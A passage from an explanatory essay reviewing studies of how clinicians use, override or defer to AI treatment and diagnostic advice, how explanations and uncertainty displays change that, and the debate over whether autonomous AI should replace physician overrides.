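In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested how clinicians respond to advice from a real model. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician using newer records and picked four past patients for whom its recommendation differed from doctors' most common choice. For example, it might recommend vasopressors and no fluid where doctors usually gave fluid and no vasopressors. The 24 participants, all intensive care clinicians in one American hospital system, worked through the cases on a video call while thinking aloud. They saw the AI's advice for every patient except the first. For each drug, they chose only whether to increase it, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

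The clinicians' choices fully matched the AI's 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't. The advice seemed to move them away from ordinary practice, since their agreement with senior doctors' usual choice fell from 63% to 50%. But of the 36 decisions that departed from that usual choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation. Most of the others were a third plan, different from both the usual choice and the AI's recommendation.

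The recordings help explain this. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Decided every case on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took parts of the advice, such as one drug but not the other, or put off a change |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it completely in some cases and dismissed it in others |
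| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

Half the clinicians negotiated, following only part of a recommendation. Many studies would miss this because they record only whether a doctor accepts or rejects advice. Patients would often be treated this way, and the system's track record doesn't cover partly followed recommendations.

The clinicians tended to accept advice when they were unsure or the patient looked fairly stable. One clinician who would have given fluid agreed to try vasopressors because "it's a coin toss anyway". The clinicians tended to reject advice that went against guidelines or their own habits, and sometimes that advice was flawed. When the model recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, one clinician compared it to "sprinkling water on her". Such small volumes came from how the program divided fluid doses into bands and had little to do with what the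 patient needed.

The same instinct could also lead clinicians to reject a reasonable plan. Another clinician refused to give vasopressors before fluid because "We never jump straight to vasopressors". In the 2026 trial of early septic shock, patients who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors did about as well as the others. This suggests that the clinician's rule was too strict, though it doesn't prove the model was right about this patient. Both clinicians objected because the advice was unfamiliar, but only one of them identified a fault in the system.

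Like the Imperial experiment, the study had no correct answers to compare decisions against, so it can't show whether ignoring, trusting or negotiating with the AI leads to better care. Some of the same researchers later argued more generally, in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), that measures such as trust and acceptance often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians.

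### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and its treatment so that they would know the correct answers. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the treatment and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The researchers had set the same recovery rates for both groups, so the labels were meaningless. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

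| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

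In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful treatment from many patients because of a false label. Each physician treated about ten fewer patients in the "less sensitive" group, which at the programmed recovery rates means about five fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, they rated a useless treatment as moderately effective, and rated it as more effective where the AI had predicted it would be.

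Part of the reason may be that physicians made the labels look correct by following them. In the first experiment, they treated most of the "highly sensitive" patients and fewer of the others. As a result, about 65% of the first group would have recovered, compared with about 48% of the second. A physician who looked only at which patients recovered would have concluded that the AI was right. To find the error, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. The same selection problem makes hospital records misleading, but here the physicians created it themselves in a single session.

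That can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence was easier to see in the second experiment. The average physician left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway. The physicians still rated the treatment 47 for that group.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental, so they may have treated its labels like an established protocol. This is a fair defence of their choices about whom to treat, but a weaker defence of their ratings of how well the treatment had worked. It is also unclear how much it mattered that the labels came from an AI. An earlier version of the experiment, with members of the public and no explicit mention of AI, gave similar results, and physicians'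 attitudes to AI made no detectable difference in the first of the new experiments.

Most of these physicians didn't work out that the system was wrong, even though they saw every result immediately and had only one treatment and no complications to consider. The woman's doctor, like others on real wards, sees a few disagreements a month and may never hear who was alive after 90 days, and so has much less chance of learning from experience which advice to trust.

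### Diagnoses with a known answer

Researchers have studied wrong advice most often in diagnosis, where they can score every answer. *Do as AI say* (2021), an influential early test by Gaube and colleagues, used eight cases chosen by a panel of radiologists. According to the newsletter article *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?*, 27% of radiologists and 41% of less experienced physicians gave a wrong diagnosis after inaccurate advice.

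Training in AI does not remove the problem. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half the physicians received accurate suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

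The physicians given accurate advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect performance on the other half, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The two groups put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

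Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically. But a physician who spotted and ignored every error would probably still have scored lower, because the other group had correct suggestions to help them. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the absence of good advice, and the trial can't separate the two because it had no group working without AI.

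*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the dilemma. Its AI was more accurate than the doctors and gave a diagnosis without a confidence score, a highlighted image or any other explanation. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors in Seoul each diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums, then did so again three months later with the AI's answer in view. Their accuracy on the main diagnosis rose from about 64% to 90%, still below the 95% the AI achieved alone.

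The doctors' first answers differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those, and about 96% of these final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and only about 32% of those final diagnoses were correct. Overrides improve on always following the AI only if more than half are correct. These fell well below that, so they lowered the doctors' accuracy.

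But the doctors had some ability to spot bad advice. The counts imply that they rejected roughly 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. Most of their overrides were still mistaken, because the AI was wrong so rarely that 15% of its right answers outnumbered 70% of its wrong ones. Doctors with this ability can still do harm by acting on it, as in the break-even calculation for a veto.

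The 70% figure is rough because all the wrong answers came from only five photographs. The doctors also typically spent three seconds on each image, and after three months some may have changed their minds without the AI's influence. With a patient in front of them and time to think, they might have been better at judging when to override the AI.

### Experience, order and the size of the error

More experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better, but it can still make them much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with help from a pretend AI. When its suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

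However, a doctor can resist the AI's errors by distrusting everything it recommends, without telling good advice from bad. In the eardrum study, the three professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements and the senior residents in 84%. The professors had been much more accurate than the residents without the AI, but with it they reached 90% accuracy and the residents 94%. Three professors are too few to support a general claim about experts, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found similarly mixed results. Two of the studies found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Of the ten that looked at how expertise affected clinicians' decisions, five found that experts agreed with AI less often in general, and five found no clear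 pattern.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The Imperial doctors had to commit to a dose first, whereas the physicians in the invented-disease experiments saw the AI's label before deciding anything. This may be one reason the Imperial doctors seem so much better at telling good advice from bad, although the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure. Deferring more improves decisions when the advice is right, so the stronger argument for judging first is that it lets doctors see when they disagree with the AI. A doctor who has already settled on 0.09 micrograms will notice that the AI's 0.18 is double, but might have thought 0.18 looked reasonable on seeing it first.

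Larger errors should be easier to catch, and the results loosely fit this. The Imperial doctors stopped most of the extreme doses. The Pakistani physicians did noticeably worse with errors that their trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. But one study used doses and the other diagnoses, and neither varied the size of the error, so comparing them can't show how quickly detection falls as errors get smaller. Doctors facing the dilemma most need this information for moderate differences, such as a doubled dose.

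There is very little other evidence on treatment decisions. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 36 concerned diagnosis and only three concerned prescribing. Only two took place in real clinical settings. Like the Imperial trial, the Pakistani one used far more bad advice than a hospital would tolerate, which may have kept the doctors unusually alert.

Simulated patients with diabetes, like those in the insulin-dosing tests, could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers could show doctors pairs of unfamiliar doses, one better and one worse than the doctors' own, and count how often they accept the better one. Success with simulated diabetes might not carry over to sepsis, but if doctors did no better than chance, that would be a strong reason to doubt that they can tell good noradrenaline recommendations from bad ones.

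## What explanations and other added information change

If clinicians can't reliably tell good doses from bad ones by looking at them, the obvious remedy is to add an explanation, which could take several forms. Next to the recommended 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline for the 84-year-old woman, the screen could list the inputs that most affected the calculation. It could give a medical argument, for example that she has already retained 3.5 litres of fluid and more would probably end up in her lungs. Or it could show how reliable the advice is, for example by noting that only 12 past patients in her condition received such a high dose.

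A true account of the calculation may make no medical sense to the doctor, and a persuasive medical argument may have nothing to do with how the program chose the dose, especially if a language model wrote it afterwards. Neither kind of explanation shows how often such advice is right. *Critical Engagement*, by Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, distinguishes models simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a weighted sum of a few measurements, from models that need a second program to approximate what they do. The approximation may be poor.

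### The explanations on the Imperial screen

The doctors in the Imperial simulation did have explanations, invented like the advice itself. Festor and colleagues displayed four kinds at once, all modelled on real ones for reinforcement learning systems:

- a sentence on how much better the system rated the recommended dose than the alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality that it predicted if the dose changed
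- the five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had influenced it most during training

A doctor could see from the difference in ratings whether the system had found one option much better than the others or only slightly better. However, the ratings and the predicted mortality come from the same estimates as the recommendation, so any mistake in those estimates affects them too. In the earlier example of unrecorded frailty, the screen would have shown predicted mortality of 10% on the high dose and 20% on the low one. Those figures would have looked like a precise reason to prefer the high dose, even though the choice of dose made no difference.

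The list of inputs is more promising because it could expose an incorrect one. If blood pressure is at the top of the list and the doctor finds that the sensor is mounted too high to read correctly, the recommendation loses most of its support. But the doctor has to check the sensor to find this out.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the gaze) against 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommended doses. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be chance with so few doctors. So the experiment gives no sign that explanations helped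 doctors catch unsafe advice, but it was too small to rule this out.

The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but gave the past cases only 1.4. Their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at each kind of explanation. Because all four kinds appeared together, the experiment can't show whether one of them would have worked better alone.

### Explained and unexplained doses

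*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier online experiment that compared AI doses given with and without an explanation. In it, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most important inputs.

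Seeing the AI's doses shifted doctors' prescriptions by 90 ml an hour for fluid and 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressor, compared with prescriptions made without advice. When doctors also saw an explanation, the shifts were 85 ml and 0.05 micrograms. They took about 80 seconds per case with or without the explanation, so they can't have studied it for long.

Some of them commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. But an accurate explanation of a new discovery may look as implausible as an explanation of a mistake, so the doctor still doesn't know whether to follow or override the advice.

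Clinicians still prefer explanations. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their rebuilt AI Clinician, participants found the advice more useful and felt more confident when it came with an explanation or a comparison of alternative treatments. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the decisions are also better, which neither study could measure.

### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

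Researchers who use questions with known answers can measure separately how explanations affect clinicians' responses to right and wrong advice. Early results were discouraging. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models made clinicians less accurate. According to the University of Michigan, explanations showed that these models were using irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. In another experiment, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians received good and bad antidepressant recommendations with various explanations. The 2023 prescribing paper cites a study of psychiatric drug advice, apparently this one, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from the bad recommendations.

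In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in a larger experiment with 257 medical students in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 questions, and every question described a patient and offered five drugs, one of them correct. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then divided them again. Half also saw GPT-4o's reasons. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, and the students scored 62% on a similar test without its advice.

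Accuracy here means the share of points that a student finally put on the correct drug. When the AI was right, explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. The net effect was:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

If the 6.3-point gain when the AI is right and the 4.9-point loss when it is wrong stayed the same with a less accurate AI, they would cancel out at an accuracy of about 44%, where 6.3p = 4.9(1 − p). Taking the two estimates at opposite ends of their 95% confidence intervals gives a break-even accuracy as low as 19% or as high as 62%. An undated draft of the study, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would put the break-even accuracy at 52%.

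Explanations improved decisions on average, but mainly by making students defer more to the AI, which helped because the AI was more accurate than they were. Students averaged about 68% without explanations and about 71% with them. A student who always put all 100 points on the AI's choice would have scored 73%.

The averages also include questions on which the student and the AI already agreed. Where the student's first choice was wrong and the AI was right, explanations added 13.9 points. Where the student was right and the AI was wrong, they subtracted 14.4. In disagreements where one of the two is right, explanations therefore help only if the AI is right more than about 51% of the time. In the earlier studies of doctors reading scans and other images, a more accurate AI was right in 56% to 68% of disagreements, so the net gain at those rates would be roughly 1.5 to 5 points. When a doctor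 has strong evidence against the advice that the AI lacks, the AI may be right well under half the time, and a persuasive explanation would then do harm.

The results were worse for students who were competent but suitably unsure of themselves. Explanations raised their scores by 3.6 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 12.4 when it was wrong, so the AI would have to be right about 78% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. These students were a subgroup of medical students and may not represent specialists, but the result is a reason not to assume that skilled doctors benefit from explanations as much as beginners do.

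Khanna and colleagues argue that this happens because a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and people take fluency as a sign of accuracy. Consistent with this, explanations increased the students' confidence even when the advice was wrong. In a smaller trial of 111 novice medical students, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

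### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The most favourable recent result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis.

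Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists followed its advice give only partial support (the ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct):

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
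| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They did better partly because they followed correct advice more often and partly because GPT-4 was correct more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this also removed many of the cases where help could matter most. In another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

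The ranked list shows more clearly that added information can mislead. It gives five possible diagnoses with reasons, so it looks like a careful differential diagnosis, and radiologists who saw it usually followed the first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for other diagnoses because a list of five seems complete.

### Skin images

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 seems to show that doctors can resist bad explanations. In its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care doctors images of skin diseases. The AI's diagnosis came with a confidence figure alone, a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation by a language model. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that wrong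 advice did not mislead the doctors and that they did best without an explanation.

Both claims need qualifying. Without the AI, the doctors put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the confidence figure alone and by 17.7 with the language model's explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. Medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task, which is better evidence that experience helps.

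The language model's explanations did help the doctors in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better than it did without AI. This could matter because a doctor who knows when they are unsure can ask for help. The students in Wuhan showed the opposite effect, perhaps because of the difference in expertise.

Members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, and their accuracy had more room to fall. With the language model's explanation, it rose 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. With the confidence figure alone, it rose 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell 14.6 when the AI was wrong.

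### Reasons a clinician can check

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) helps to explain the mixed results. In this experiment, 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice that came with no explanation, a text explanation, a visual one, or both. Text explanations led participants to rely too much on the advice. Explanations helped when a right answer came with a sound explanation or a wrong answer came with a visibly faulty one. Sound explanations for wrong answers misled participants, and faulty explanations made them less likely to accept right answers.

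An explanation therefore helps a clinician tell good advice from bad only if it tends to look worse when the advice is worse, and the clinician can see this. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, which similarly concluded that explanations seldom make a person and an AI together better than either alone unless they help the person verify the answer. Skin lesions are well suited to this kind of checking, because a doctor who is told that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports that diagnosis was more accurate with explanations like those dermatologists give.

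The woman's doctor can check parts of an explanation in the same way, by measuring her blood pressure, fluid balance and urine output. A mistake in any of these is a good reason to distrust the dose. But correct inputs don't establish the most important claim, that the higher dose gives her a better chance of survival.

### The case for interpretable systems

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu could reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind of explanation. *Critical Engagement* defends explanations that accurately show how a model reached its answer, and a language model's justification may not do that. In their example, a doctor prefers treatment X, but a transparent model recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that the patient's ethnic group has a higher genetic risk of a certain disease, and changes the plan. In another case,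 the doctor might find that the model had made a false association and reject its advice.

In both cases the doctor learns something that an unexplained recommendation would not reveal. Researchers can learn from a model too. The paper mentions one that linked creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, to outcomes after a form of heart-lung support for cardiac arrest. This finding led to a new score for choosing patients. Such learning is an advantage of transparency even if explanations do little for the decision at hand. But the doctor in the example had time to investigate, whereas the woman needs a dose within minutes. Lim and co-authors also accept that the most capable models may have no explanation that is both faithful and understandable.

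A hospital might have to choose between an accurate opaque system and a less accurate one that doctors can understand. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) includes a paper, written with Sparrow and Howard, that defends the understandable one. Patients benefit only from advice that doctors use, and use well, so the system with the better test score may help them less in practice.

Whether that is so depends on how the reasons change doctors' behaviour. In the earlier example of 100 patients, unaided doctors are right for 80 and an opaque AI for 90, with independent errors. The AI is right and the doctor wrong for 18 patients, and the doctor is right and the AI wrong for eight. If doctors follow half of the AI's advice when they disagree with it, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, they get 80 + 9 − 4 = 85 patients right.

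Suppose that an interpretable system is right for only 86 patients. It is right when the doctor is wrong for about 17 patients, and wrong when the doctor is right for about 11. If its reasons lead doctors to accept three-quarters of its good advice in these disagreements but only a quarter of its bad advice, they get about 90 patients right, five more than with the more accurate opaque system. But if the reasons persuade them to follow three-quarters of its advice whether it is right or wrong, they get between 84 and 85, slightly fewer than with the opaque system. The experiments so far mostly resemble the second case, though they tested added explanations, not simple models that doctors can read for themselves.

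### Telling the clinician when to doubt

The screen could show clinicians when to be careful with a recommendation, instead of giving reasons to follow it. One way is to display calibrated uncertainty, meaning that advice given with 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that systems that estimate their own uncertainty might help users recognise flawed advice.

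Khanna and colleagues tested a version of this. Half their students saw one recommended drug, and half saw two drugs with percentages, such as 70% for one and 30% for the other:

| Display | Accuracy when AI right | Accuracy when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with percentages | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with percentages, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

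Without explanations, the percentages made students less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled, leaving both groups about 68% accurate. The students seem to have become more cautious in general, and some of the gain on wrong advice may have come from seeing a second drug that was sometimes correct.

Adding an explanation to wrong advice lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when they saw percentages and by 3.1 points when they didn't, so Khanna and colleagues say that percentages amplified the harm of explanations. Students who saw both percentages and an explanation still did better on wrong advice than those who saw a single drug with an explanation (11.6% against 7.3%). The researchers also estimate that showing explanations only when the AI is very confident would produce more benefit than always showing them, but this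 projection depends on the AI being right more often when it is confident.

Calibration is hard to check for sepsis doses because nobody can count how often the recommended dose was best. A dosing system can calculate how much its estimates would vary with a different sample of patients, but that range covers only chance and would not reveal a confounder like the unrecorded frailty.

A warning that the patient is unlike the training data avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require knowing the right dose. The system only has to compare the woman with the patients in its records and count how many of them received a dose close to 0.75 micrograms. No trial seems to have tested how clinicians respond to such warnings. The skin study offers some indirect support for them, since its AI tended to do poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features. The warning would miss any difference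 that isn't in the records, such as frailty. Doctors might also learn to ignore it if it appeared for most very old or very sick patients.

Error rates for similar patients would be the most useful addition where they can be measured. In the urgent care study, for example, doctors who had them would have known to give the AI's plan more weight for urinary symptoms than for vaginal ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is the nearest test, though it showed participants the AI's general performance figures rather than its error rates for similar patients. Participants recommended a confirmatory test in 45% of negative cases, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score, a conventional checklist. With an explanation of how each feature contributed, they did so in 51%, not significantly different from 45%. The performance figures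 therefore seem to have prompted extra checking.

No hospital has error rates of this kind for sepsis doses. A hospital could still show how often the system, when working properly, recommends a dose that far from the doctor's plan. In the invented malfunction figures earlier, a working system did so once in 1,000 recommendations, and most eightfold doses came from faults. A hospital could estimate that rate from a log of recommendations and doctors' planned doses if it had tested the system for faults during the same period.

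## Who should have the final say, and on which cases

Neither a doctor's judgement nor an explanation on the screen reliably separates good recommendations from bad ones. A hospital that installs a dosing system therefore has to decide in advance what happens when a doctor disagrees with the system. It could let clinicians override any recommendation, which is the usual arrangement. It could have the pump give the 84-year-old woman 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline whatever her doctor thinks. Or it could allow overrides of only some recommendations. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) describes four levels of autonomy in prescribing, from AI that only assists to AI that acts alone under set protocols, and puts most products on the market at the two lowest.

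### The argument against human overrides

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argued in the medical journal JAMA that the usual arrangement, in which a human corrects the AI's errors, may soon be bad for patients. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, concerns mental work such as diagnosing, choosing tests and prescribing. They claim that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than the two together, so human corrections will probably make the results worse.

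The better the AI is, the more likely it is that a doctor's correction is a mistake, as Emanuel explained to Southwick in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). Suppose an AI is right for 9,990 of 10,000 patients. A doctor who checks every case, catches all ten errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the good advice removes ten mistakes but adds about 100. The doctors in the eardrum study had the same problem. They rejected most of the AI's wrong answers, but overriding it still lowered their accuracy.

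Much of the evidence that AI does better than doctors comes from tests of diagnosis. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors managed 15.9% on a subset of them. In one trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it. Insulin doses are much easier to get right than noradrenaline doses, because blood glucose soon shows whether the dose was too high or too low.

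The argument depends more on the evidence about teams. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the essay relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and on a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors using it scored 76%. Emanuel and his co-authors also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency, strongest among experts, to reject a computer's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. They make an exception for radiology, where they think AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

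They forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to check how they chose their evidence. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used old versions of ChatGPT. That is fair, since newer models are much better. But the 106 experiments on teams were all published before July 2023, so they tested even older AI.

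### What the critics say

The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions by itself. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked Owens in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many people wouldn't. Their preference is a reason to keep a doctor involved, but it doesn't show that the doctor improves the treatment. The AMA's own framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), leaves more room for AI to work without human oversight than Whyte's remark does. It gives doctors the job of helping to define where that oversight "remains essential", which suggests that it may not be essential everywhere.

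TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports a stronger objection from Whyte, that many of the studies are simulations and not all of them support the essay's thesis. The cardiologist Eric Topol likewise commented that AI's superiority "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that too few studies have taken place in real clinics, and attributes this to the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment.

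Simulation matters here because written cases are a poor test of how well clinicians override AI advice. They leave out the private information that gives clinicians their best grounds for an override. The essay's comparison with chess, where computers alone now beat teams of humans and computers, has the same weakness, because both players can see the whole board and so neither has private information.

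In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects to replacing clinicians with AI before studies have compared what happens to patients. He draws on decades of work on improving the quality of care. Hospitals measured processes, such as whether staff followed a guideline, because these are easier to count than deaths or complications, but some of those measures had little to do with whether patients got better. Most studies that favour AI also measure a process, such as naming the right diagnosis or choosing the right test.

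This is a good objection to acting on the essay now, but the same standard applies to human oversight, which hospitals adopted without a trial showing that it saves lives. In *Clinician in the loop* (2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that patients cannot rely on the clinician as a failsafe, and that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They accept something close to Emanuel's premise that the human check is weak, but they do not conclude that the AI should decide alone.

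### How teams compare with AI alone

The essay draws on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks from reading scans to spotting fake reviews. It reports differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

On average, people working with AI did 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone but 0.74 better than people alone. So a hospital whose doctors now work without AI would probably gain by giving them a system more accurate than they are and letting them override it, but on this evidence it would gain more by letting the system decide.

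Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. They describe an experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so their overrides lowered accuracy by four points compared with the AI alone.

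These experiments may underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, teams did 0.31 worse than the better party. When they had both explanations and feedback, teams did about 0.3 better, although the estimate is uncertain enough to include no gain. No study had varied the feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. The result is less encouraging for sepsis than for other tasks, because a doctor who overrides a recommended noradrenaline dose may never find out whether the override was right.

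Newer trials with doctors don't show a consistent loss. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which the essay cites, doctors used an ordinary chatbot as they liked. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused that trial's cases and scoring with 70 doctors and a customised GPT-4. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses.

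| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% |

(The first row gives medians and the others give means.) Most of the gap between the team and the AI disappeared in the second trial, although the AI was no better than in the first. The improvement seems to have come from how the doctor and AI worked together. However, Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about ten points, so it could have missed a small loss from involving the doctor. Seeing the AI's assessment raised doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases but lowered them in 8%.

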